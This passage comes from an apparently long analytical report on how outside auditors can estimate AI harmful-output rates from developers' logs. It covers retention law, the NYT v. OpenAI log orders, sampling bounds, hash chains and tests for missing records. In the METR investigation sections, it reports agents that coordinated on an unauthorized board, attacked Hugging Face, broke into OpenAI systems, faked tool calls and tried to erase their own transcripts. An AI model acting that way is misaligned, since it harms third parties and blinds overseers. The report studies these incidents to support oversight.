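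By September, Anthropic had moved much closer to this position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets business customers store their records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of the traffic and sends any flags directly to the customer. The rollout was due to begin in the autumn. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the models that the June rule covered.

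These designs protect trade secrets and patients' data, and they may catch attackers nearly as well as central storage does. But they make an outside audit harder because they spread the records to be sampled across many holders. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. If each customer held its own records, an auditor might need 100 permissions, and the companies that refused could differ from those that agreed. The developer might also never learn which flags were right, because the customer's staff would review them.

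### Legal minimums and limits

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company responsible for the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change this period.

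These duties would be of little help to an auditor of an ordinary chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it to rank job applicants, and the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models set no retention period for conversations. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. A bank that built its own recruitment tool on another company's model would therefore have to keep the tool's logs, while the model's developer might keep nothing. If the developer sold the recruitment tool itself, it would have to meet both the high-risk requirements and the rules for general-purpose models.

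Even if a system is covered by the duty, its logs may not contain what an auditor needs. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it doesn't expressly require logging every prompt and output. The duties also don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

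The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company may keep data that identifies people. Article 5 allows the company to keep it only as long as its purposes require, and Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. Both articles include limited exceptions for research and statistics with suitable safeguards, and Article 17 also has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A developer could therefore argue for keeping a small, protected sample to estimate a harm rate, but would find it harder to justify storing every conversation in case an auditor might want one. Truly anonymous data, such as monthly totals, falls outside the GDPR.

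### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright case in New York shows how far a court can override a developer's deletion rules. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI, and in January 2025 they raised its deletion of some ChatGPT output logs with the court. At a hearing on January 22, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. Instead, she asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws.

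By May, Wang had changed her mind. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve these chats without an order. A letter from the news organizations also suggested that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On May 13, she directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

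OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the order's limits. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the records separately from its other data, and only a small legal and security team could access them. The duty to keep new records ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI continued to store some of the data created from April to September 2025, but it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

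OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request, so an order in mid-May could save chats that users had deleted since about mid-April. Most of the chats users deleted in the weeks after the January hearing were probably already gone.

#### The 20 million conversations

According to the lawyer Andrew Lee in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news organizations wanted a sample of 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had preserved, and OpenAI offered 20 million. Lee says 20 million is 0.5% of the logs, but it is at most 0.2% of tens of billions. The random sample came from the retained logs, so it missed any conversation that OpenAI had already deleted. If people were more likely to delete embarrassing or risky chats, the sample would underrepresent those chats.

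In proposing how to sample, OpenAI had relied on a Californian case, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which the judge used Cochran's formula to set a sample size. The formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²,

where p is the expected rate and e is the acceptable margin of error, at 95% confidence. If about half of all records have some feature, 9,604 are enough to estimate its share to within one percentage point. A sample of that size is far too small for a harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations.

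The plaintiff in the Californian case received a sample of 5 million records. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, that sample would contain about 500 harmful conversations and give an interval of plus or minus 9% of the estimated rate. The New York sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 2,000 and give plus or minus 4%. If the rate were 1 in a million, the New York sample would contain about 20 harmful conversations, enough for a rough estimate of plus or minus 44%.

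#### Privacy objections and the court's answers

OpenAI wanted to hand over only the results of a keyword search, objecting that each record was a complete conversation with many exchanges. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, it compared handing over a record to letting someone overhear an entire private discussion instead of a five-second snippet.

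On November 7, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million records. She found that OpenAI had not explained why two existing safeguards were inadequate. A protective order restricted the use of evidence in the case, and OpenAI had already spent two and a half months de-identifying every record. She also found that OpenAI had not explained why it followed the Californian case on sampling but not on handing over the whole sample.

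When District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but he thought the small size of the sample relative to the full logs, the de-identification and the protective order were enough to protect them. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, which Stein distinguished because ChatGPT's users had submitted their messages voluntarily. He found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard is deferential, so his decision isn't an independent finding that nobody could identify the users.

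The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that de-identification offers little protection because researchers can often connect "anonymized" records to individuals with a little work. This is a serious objection to using chat logs, because a user who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with an employer may be recognizable even after software deletes their name. The protective order restricts what people who read such a conversation may do with it, but it doesn't make the conversation anonymous. An auditor should likewise rely more on controlled access than on promises of anonymity.

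#### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, Moreno reports. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, says the judges have ordered OpenAI to produce more than 100 million logs in total, but this figure is unconfirmed. As of November 2, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (a decision without a full trial) on the copyright question, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

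The case is good evidence that giving outsiders large samples is technically feasible. In a few months, OpenAI de-identified about 20 times as many conversations as an auditor would need to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%. The case is much weaker evidence that a developer would do this for an auditor. Almost a year passed between the January 2025 hearing and Stein's decision, even though a court could order OpenAI to comply. If an auditor's request for API records took that long, every ordinary record from the day of the request would have been deleted about eleven months before the auditor got an answer.

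### What a 30-day window does to an annual audit

Suppose the invented service deletes every conversation after 30 days, and an auditor visits once a year, on December 31. The auditor can sample December's conversations, which are about 8% of the year's traffic. If the harmful-output rate was 1 in 10,000 in every month except March, when a faulty update caused 130,000 harmful conversations, the year's total is

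11 × 10,000 + 130,000 = 240,000 out of 1.2 billion, or 2 in 10,000.

The auditor would report about 1 in 10,000, which is correct for December but half the annual rate. A larger sample from December would not bring the estimate closer to the annual rate.

Ordinary variation between months causes a similar problem. Let c be the standard deviation of the monthly rates divided by their average. If traffic is equal in every month and the auditor examines k months chosen at random, the 95% interval for the annual rate is roughly plus or minus

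1.96 × c × √((1 − k/12) ÷ k),

even if the auditor reads and correctly labels every conversation in those months. With c = 0.5, one month gives about 94% and four months give about 40%. A large c is plausible, given the variation that Williams and colleagues saw within one model's deployment.

A fixed annual audit date is worse than a random one because the developer knows which month will count. It could tighten its safeguards for that month and relax them afterward. Twelve visits a year, 30 days apart, would cover about 360 days of the year, but an auditor who can come every month might as well arrange to collect records continuously.

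### Sampling, holding or keeping only the labels

A developer could sample records as they arrive and keep only the sample, stop all deletion when someone announces an audit, or delete the text on schedule and keep its labels and totals. The table compares these remedies for a one-year audit of the invented service, assuming the pause in deletion lasts from November 1 to the end of December.

| Remedy | Conversations stored | Part of the year covered | Can the auditor relabel them? |
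|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sample of 1 in 1,250 | 960,000 | 12 months | Yes |
| Hold from November 1 | About 300 million | About 3 months | Yes |
| Labels and totals | None | 12 months | No |

#### Continuous sampling

If each conversation has a 1 in 1,250 chance of selection, the sample contains about 80,000 conversations a month. If the harmful-output rate is steady at 1 in 10,000, a full year's sample estimates it with an interval of plus or minus 20%. One month's sample contains only about 8 harmful conversations, too few to reliably show small changes from month to month. The March sample would contain about 104, however, which is enough to easily reveal that month's faulty update.

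Keeping the text also lets the auditor apply a new definition of harm to old conversations. If an unrecognized type of harm occurred in 5,000 conversations a month, the year's sample would contain about 48 of those conversations.

The main objection to keeping a sample is that the developer has to retain some conversations that users believe they have deleted. A user with 60 conversations a year would have about a 5% chance of having at least one in the sample. The developer should tell users this, de-identify the sample soon after drawing it and delete it after the audit. In Europe, the developer would also need a lawful basis, and regulators might not accept an outside safety audit as a statistical purpose. Keeping a sample would still intrude on privacy far less than keeping everyone's conversations for longer.

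The developer shouldn't be able to predict which conversations the sample will include. Otherwise, it could apply stricter safeguards to those conversations, and the sample would no longer represent the service.

#### A hold when the audit begins

A hold requires no preparation before the audit. With a 30-day retention period, a hold on November 1 saves most of October's conversations and all later ones. The auditor can then choose any sampling design and, if the records still link conversations to accounts, follow one user over several weeks. A small continuous sample of separate conversations would rarely let the auditor follow a user this way.

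But the hold saves no records from March, and it overrides every user's deletion choices even though auditors need fewer than a million conversations to answer the question. The developer also learns from the hold that an audit has begun. A hold makes more sense after a known incident, when investigators need every record from only a few accounts.

#### Labels and totals without the text

Labels and totals take up little space, and a developer can keep them for years without keeping any conversations. Anthropic stores classifier scores for up to seven years, which shows that this is practical. The method can also cover customers with zero data retention if the software labels each conversation before discarding it.

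If only totals are stored, nobody can check the labels afterwards. Suppose a judge model with 90% sensitivity flagged 10.9 in 10,000 conversations in May and 20.9 in June. Without the text, the auditor can't tell whether the rate of harmful conversations rose about twelvefold or the judge's specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%.

The developer could reduce this problem by having outside reviewers label a random sample each month before the text is deleted, and storing their labels beside the judge's. This would work for harms the reviewers know about, but they could not go back to the conversations if someone later identified a new kind of harm.

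The best arrangement for most services is probably to keep a continuous sample of text and monthly totals for all traffic. Auditors can use the sample to estimate the rate of harmful outputs and can relabel the text later, and the totals show how many conversations the sample represents. For customers who hold their own records, the same sampling rule would have to run inside their cloud accounts, and their contracts with the developer would have to let an auditor read the sampled text.

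## What missing records do to an estimate

A record may be missing from an audit because the developer never logged the output, deleted the record on schedule, or chose not to share it with the auditor. Any of these decisions can change the estimated rate of harmful outputs, and the sample may still look normal.

### Where the developer's choices come in

1. What the software logs. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated check for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, looks for logs that omit required kinds of event, lack fields such as the time or the output, or hold only a sample.
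2. What the developer deletes, and when. This includes text it never stores because a customer has zero data retention.
3. Which products and customers are in the sampling frame. Williams and colleagues, for example, left business and API traffic out of theirs.
4. Which dates are in scope.
5. Who runs the query that pulls the records. If the developer writes the search, the auditor sees only what matches it. METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts and to run classifiers over training data themselves, The Decoder reports.

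The choice of which records an auditor sees matters even when the developer cooperates. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor work on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period under study as June 26 to July 13. This left out the agents' earlier use of unauthorized message boards in training, which began in May, and the part of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems that came after July 13. METR could not search OpenAI's data directly. It first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had touched the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

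OpenAI had selected the smaller set for signs of attack, so it was a poor basis for estimating what share of the agents joined in. In the wider data, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part. The selection would have made OpenAI's agents look worse, and METR describes the company as forthcoming, so a skewed set of records does not prove bad faith.

### Innocent, commercial and deliberate gaps

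Let m be the share of conversations that are missing from the frame, r the harmful-output rate among the recorded conversations, and s the rate among the missing ones. The true rate is

R = (1 − m) × r + m × s,

so an auditor who reports r is wrong by r − R = m × (r − s). The error depends on how many records are missing and how much they differ from the rest, but not on why they are missing. The table shows four possible gaps in a month of the invented service, whose true rate is 1 in 10,000.

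| Gap | Missing conversations | Harmful ones among them | Rate in the remaining records, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fails to save the longest conversations | 1 million | 5,000 | 0.51 |
| Business customers pay for zero data retention, and some have badly behaved agents | 20 million | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Business customers pay for zero data retention, and all their use is harmless | 20 million | 0 | 1.25 |
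| The developer deletes harmful conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |

A software fault that loses records of the longest conversations distorts the estimate almost exactly as much as fraud does. Such a fault is plausible, and OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Other kinds of innocent gaps are well documented. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. If harm is as common in the lost records as in the surviving ones, r equals s and the estimate is still right. But because the loss grows with the number of writers, it probably most affects customers who run many agents in parallel, and those customers may not be typical.

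*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs an agent and writes its log). When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, it dropped replies on 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 records looked complete. The rejected calls never ran, so leaving them out barely affects a count of harmful actions, but a count of harmful outputs would miss any harmful calls the model had proposed.

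Commercial gaps arise because privacy attracts customers and logging costs money. A system that replies before it has safely stored the record is faster, but it loses the record if it crashes in between. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the difference in speed with a prototype on a single computer. It handled about 27,000 requests a second when it didn't wait for storage and about 240 when it did. Even the slower rate is not much of an obstacle at the scale of the invented service. Its billion replies a month average 386 a second, which two such machines could handle outside peak hours.

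### Bounds when a known share is missing

A developer may know how many conversations took place even if it has no text for some of them. Suppose 8% of the month's conversations are missing and the other 92% show a rate of 1 in 10,000. The auditor knows nothing about the missing part except that its rate lies between 0 and 1, so

(1 − m) × r ≤ R ≤ (1 − m) × r + m.

The missing conversations make up 8% of the total, so the true rate is between 0.92 in 10,000, if none of them were harmful, and about 8%, if they all were. In a month of 100 million conversations, anywhere from 9,200 to about 8 million could have been harmful.

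*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this kind of analysis, calls these worst-case bounds, the widest range that fits the observed data. The distance between them is m, no matter how many of the surviving records the auditor reads. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that an auditor can't narrow the bounds without more information if a record's chance of being missing depends on the outcome, which here is whether the conversation was harmful.

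According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, then abandoned them because they were often too conservative. They are even less helpful for rare harms. To keep the upper bound within 20% of an observed rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to account for all but about 2,000 of its 100 million conversations.

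An assumption about the missing part can narrow the range. If its rate is at most k times the rate in the recorded part, then

R ≤ r × (1 − m + k × m).

With k = 10, the upper bound is (0.92 + 0.8) × 1 in 10,000, or 1.72 in 10,000. The table gives the bounds per 10,000 for other gaps, using the same recorded rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Share missing | Lower bound | Upper bound, k = 10 | Upper bound, k = 100 | Upper bound, no assumption |
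|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.99 | 101 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 1.72 | 8.92 | 801 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 3.70 | 30.7 | 3,001 |

Choosing k = 10 lowers the upper bound for an 8% gap by a factor of more than 400, and nothing in the surviving records supports that choice. An auditor who publishes "at most 1.72 in 10,000" therefore has to state the assumption in the same sentence. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) warns of "incredible certitude", or exact findings that rest on assumptions the researcher can't defend. He argues that people with different views can more easily agree on a range that rests on weak assumptions.

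Whether a factor of 10 is reasonable depends on why the records are missing. Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment at least eight times as often in conversations about relationships as in those about software, so the factor could easily approach 10 if the missing records are concentrated among certain customers or topics. It could far exceed 10 if records are missing according to whether a classifier flagged them, since flagged conversations in the earlier worked example were 1,800 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones.

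Let k be the harmful-output rate in the missing records divided by the rate in the remaining records. An auditor who can't defend any value of k can report the value at which a claim would fail. If 8% of records are missing, the rest have a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the developer promises an overall rate below 2 in 10,000, the promise holds unless k is at least 13.5. Readers can then judge whether a ratio that high is likely.

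Sampling error widens the range further. If the auditor estimates the recorded rate to within 20% from a sample of 960,000 conversations, the bounds for k = 10 become roughly 0.74 and 2.06 in 10,000. A larger sample could at best narrow them to 0.92 and 1.72 in 10,000.

### Why totals do not reveal targeted removal

These bounds require a known m, and a developer that removes records on purpose will want m to look like zero. Suppose it deletes 5,000 of the invented service's 10,000 harmful conversations before the audit. The rate in the remaining records is

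5,000 ÷ 99,995,000 = 0.5 in 10,000,

half the true rate, while the number of records has changed by 0.005%. A random sample of a million would contain about 50 harmful conversations and give an interval of about 0.36 to 0.64 in 10,000. It excludes the true rate, and nothing in the sample would warn the auditor.

An exact count from another source, such as billing, could in principle expose the difference. But if crashes and software faults lose even 0.1% of records, 100,000 would be missing anyway, and another 5,000 would be hard to notice. The developer could also add 5,000 copies of harmless conversations with new times and account numbers, and the totals would match exactly.

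Rarer harms are easier to hide, because a developer can remove half of them by deleting a share of its records equal to half the harmful-output rate. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, that is 50 records out of 100 million. The developer doesn't need to know exactly which conversations are harmful. If it deleted 278,000 of the 500,000 flagged conversations at random, it would remove about 5,000 harmful ones and shrink the log by only 0.28%.

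A missing share of 0.005% isn't small when the true rate of harm is only 1 in 10,000. An auditor who somehow learned that 5,000 records were missing would calculate that same rate as the worst-case upper bound.

### Integrity and completeness

Developers can offer logs that nobody can secretly edit, usually by using a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. Each log entry in the chain contains the previous entry's hash, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain unless someone recalculates every hash that follows. To make such a recalculation detectable, the developer can give an outside party a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint.

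This protects integrity, the property that the supplied records have not changed since someone made them. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out a proof that it does not establish completeness, the property that every relevant event has a record. The running example is a company's claim that a person approved every email its agent sent. The argument goes as follows:

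1. The audited party writes its own log and can leave an action out.
2. Two different histories can therefore produce the same log. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email c without approval, and the log omits c.
3. A sound rule for judging evidence never accepts a false claim or rejects a true one.
4. The rule sees the same log in both histories, so it must give the same verdict. The claim is true in one and false in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".
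5. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints apply only to the entries the party submits. Email c never became an entry, so all the checks succeed in both histories.

Cryptography applied to the supplied entries therefore cannot show that the claim is true. The same reasoning applies to harmful outputs. A log with a harmful-output rate of 0.5 in 10,000 is consistent both with a month in which the developer recorded everything and with one in which 5,000 harmful conversations were never logged.

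*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain of records. Beshane concedes that the prototype has this limit. It signs a receipt for each record and groups the records into signed, chained batches, but whoever holds the signing key can leave out records before signing a batch.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a test by Dai and colleagues, who added a hash chain to the log of a coding tool named aider and then made the tool write false records. The tool omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers detected the false records in all 28 by comparing the log with a separate one they kept outside the tool.

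The hash chain was almost certain to fail, because the tool calculated each hash from an entry that was already false. The test demonstrates the principle well, but it doesn't measure how often real logs are wrong. The study's untouched records are better evidence of that. Of these 365 records, 33 had gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

A hash chain is still useful because it limits when a developer can omit or delete harmful records. If an outside party holds January's checkpoint, the developer can't delete January's harmful conversations in December without being detected. It would have to leave them out of the log as they occurred, which means recognizing them at once. Classifiers that run during a conversation make this feasible for known harms, but much less feasible for new ones.

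A chain can also store only fingerprints and not the prompts themselves, as Beshane's prototype does. If the fingerprints are kept longer than the text, an auditor can count the conversations whose text is gone and use their share of all conversations as m.

### What the argument assumes

The proof applies only if an omitted action leaves no trace in any independent record the auditor reads. Most tests for missing records rely on comparing a log with records that someone else keeps. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where a signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The auditor still can't tell whether the log dropped an entry, the agent bypassed the log, or a person used the same account. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to prevent omissions by sending every outside action through a point that records it before carrying it out.

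Whether a record is independent depends on who is being audited. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, other teams at the same company run the mail gateway and the server that stores approvals. That may be enough if the audit covers one team and its agent, but if it covers the whole company, all of these records come from the audited party. Dai and colleagues checked their outside log against the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. That check would have a similar problem in an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the model provider would be the company under audit.

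Zhao and colleagues also assume that the audited party may omit actions from the log but never records one it didn't take. This is doubtful for agents. METR found that agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the log showed one command while another ran. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests. A developer could also invent records. Adding 100 million harmless conversations to the hypothetical service's log would halve the measured rate, even if nothing were deleted. Dropping the assumption makes the auditor's position worse, so it doesn't support the claim that signed logs are enough.

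The requirement that the rule be sound is the easiest part to dispute, because it demands certainty and auditors normally work with less. Hiding 5,000 conversations a month might require several employees to keep quiet and risk prosecution, which an auditor could reasonably consider unlikely. Zhao and colleagues leave sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter) out of the model and say its verdicts are not professional audit opinions. The proof shows that supplied records alone can't establish that they are complete. An auditor may still have grounds to believe a developer, but those grounds have to come from outside the log.

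### One record can refute a claim of no incidents

Suppose a developer claims that its agents caused no incidents this year. One authentic record of an agent breaking into another company's servers refutes the claim, even if the developer has lost half its other records. The records supplied to the auditor can't prove the claim, however many there are, because an incident might be in a record the auditor never received.

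METR's investigation shows that incomplete records can be enough to establish that something happened but not enough to rule something out. METR had only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because resets of the agents' software containers had wiped parts of many transcripts. Those records were more than enough to show that agents had attacked Hugging Face. But some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase part of their own transcripts, and METR could not rule out that one had succeeded, because a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened.

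Refuting a claim can also sometimes require complete records. If an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger, the log of that action may be enough. If the complaint is that nobody approved the action, the auditor also needs a complete list of approvals, because the approval might be in a missing record. Zhao and colleagues make this completeness a condition of the proof that one exception is enough to refute a claim.

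One harmful record can't disprove a claim that allows for some harmful outputs. If a developer claims fewer than 5,000 harmful conversations a month, the auditor needs 5,000 authentic ones from a single month to disprove it, or a random sample large enough to show that the month's log contains at least that many. If the claim is about the share of conversations that are harmful, the auditor also needs an upper limit on total traffic, because unrecorded harmless conversations would lower that share. The supplied records can therefore support a finding that there were at least 5,000 harmful conversations, but a finding that there were at most 5,000 also requires evidence about conversations missing from the log.

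## How an auditor can test for missing records

An auditor cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, so the auditor has to compare it with something the developer did not write or could not foresee, such as a bill, a message on another system, a conversation the auditor secretly held with the chatbot, or a user's screenshot. Each comparison reveals only some gaps, and a developer that knows the auditor's method can often prepare for it.

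### Matching the log with bills and computing time

A company that uses a model through an API usually pays by the token, a fragment of a word. An auditor can add up the tokens in that customer's log entries for each day and compare the sum with the bill. Missing records are much easier to detect this way than by comparing totals for the whole service, which 5,000 deletions would barely change. For example, if a small customer paid for 1,204 requests on March 3 and the developer deleted one, the log will contain only 1,203.

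Software faults lose records too, so the auditor has to find out whether the missing records differ from the rest. Suppose the bills identify each request, and 105,000 of the month's conversations appear on the bills but not in the log. Faults lost 100,000 of them at random, and the developer deleted the other 5,000 because they were harmful. The developer's classifier flags 0.5% of all traffic and 90% of harmful conversations, and its scores survive in a separate file. About 500 of the randomly lost conversations will be flagged, along with 4,500 of the deleted ones. Flags are then almost ten times as common among the missing conversations as in ordinary traffic, a difference that random faults alone are unlikely to explain. A careful developer would delete the scores as well, but their absence would also be suspicious, because a fault in the main log would not normally erase a separate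 file.

Bills can't reveal missing records for people who use a free version or pay a flat monthly fee. For them, the auditor could compare the log with the time that the developer's chips spent running the model. That time varies with the length of each conversation and with how many the chips process at once. If the auditor can predict it only to within 1%, a million missing conversations would go unnoticed. The comparison could reveal that the log omits a whole product or several days, but it would not detect targeted deletion.

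The developer also controls billing and usage metering, so it could cancel the charge when it deletes a conversation, and few customers complain that a bill is slightly too low. Invoices that customers kept are better evidence than the developer's own billing records, as are request counts from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google that offer the developer's models to their own customers.

### Tracing known events into the log

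To find missing entries, an auditor has to start with events known from other sources, such as complaints or another company's server logs, and look for a record of each one. Picking entries from the log and checking that the events happened can reveal invented entries, but not missing ones. If the auditor traces n events and finds records of x, then x ÷ n estimates the log's coverage of that kind of event. Coverage may differ for other kinds of events. For example, a log could include every email an agent sent but omit half of its file deletions.

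Tracing requires a list of events that the company did not select, with enough detail to recognize each event in the log. The company can defeat the test by influencing the list, or by learning which events are on it before handing over the log. A poor search can also mislead the auditor by making an existing record seem to be missing.

### METR and Redwood's examination of OpenAI's transcripts

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is an example of tracing. Two METR employees and a contractor, the chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The records came from OpenAI's internal evaluations and included no customer traffic, so an auditor can't use them to estimate a harmful-output rate for ChatGPT or any other product.

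The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had built their message board in a shared store of software packages. The investigators could compare a copy of the main board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. If the transcripts were complete, each message on the board should match an action in one of them.

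#### The first 285 transcripts

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for indicators of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. On the second visit, METR sampled 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of these among the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found six.

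OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. It kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to the transcripts. Allowing for failed searches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack, which means that a search designed to find the attack had missed about 70% of it.

The precision of these results depends heavily on sample size. Three out of 15 gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 48%, and six out of 15 gives about 16% to 68%. A quarter of 300 gives about 20% to 30%, without allowing for failed searches. Even the sample of 15 was enough to rule out a nearly complete set of transcripts, so an auditor can learn a lot from a small tracing test when many records are missing.

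Before the second visit, METR proposed a broader dataset but offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the full request would take substantially more time. It reversed that decision after its own test confirmed how much was missing.

#### The later 1,196 transcripts

For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the name of the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. This set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and combining them gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

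The simple search was better for an audit because an outsider could say exactly which records it should return. It also didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what an attack looks like. METR then drew 100 random messages from the same week and told an AI agent to search every transcript for the action that produced each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
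| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the transcript ended before the agent sent the message, or a reset of the agent's software container had wiped that part of it. (The detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so one of the published counts is probably off by one. This barely affects the result.)

The investigators found the responsible agent for 99 of the 100 messages, which gives a 95% interval of 94.6% to almost 100%. METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That is likely, but this sample alone can't quite establish it, because the interval starts just below 95%.

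The relevant count for the share of activity that the transcripts captured is 93 out of 100, with an interval of 86% to 97%. The investigators put the share at a bit over 90%. Using a separate method, they also estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after the agents found the board. The two results are consistent because other transcripts ended early, so resets need not account for all the missing activity.

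#### What the tracing could not detect

A random sample of messages over-represents agents that posted often. A sampled message is 250 times as likely to come from an agent that posted 500 messages as from one that posted two. Many transcripts from agents that posted little could therefore be missing without much effect on the result. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the board and the transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for the board.

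METR found agents communicating elsewhere, for example by sharing files on an outside service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication through the package store. This was consistent with the investigators' understanding, though they did not examine the estimate carefully. Their scans suggested that little relevant communication took place outside the store.

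OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the copy of the board, which it made on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that ran the board, so they might have been able to edit or delete messages. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But their first search for deception missed the falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts.

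In a stronger test, the auditor would start with Hugging Face's server logs and trace each hostile request to a transcript. OpenAI does not control those logs, and they could include requests from attackers that never used the board. The auditor would still need a way to tell OpenAI's agents from other visitors, and would have to assume that the agents had not altered the server logs during the break-in.

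#### AI agents as analysts

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators had analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could properly check in the time they had.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code submission as routine testing.

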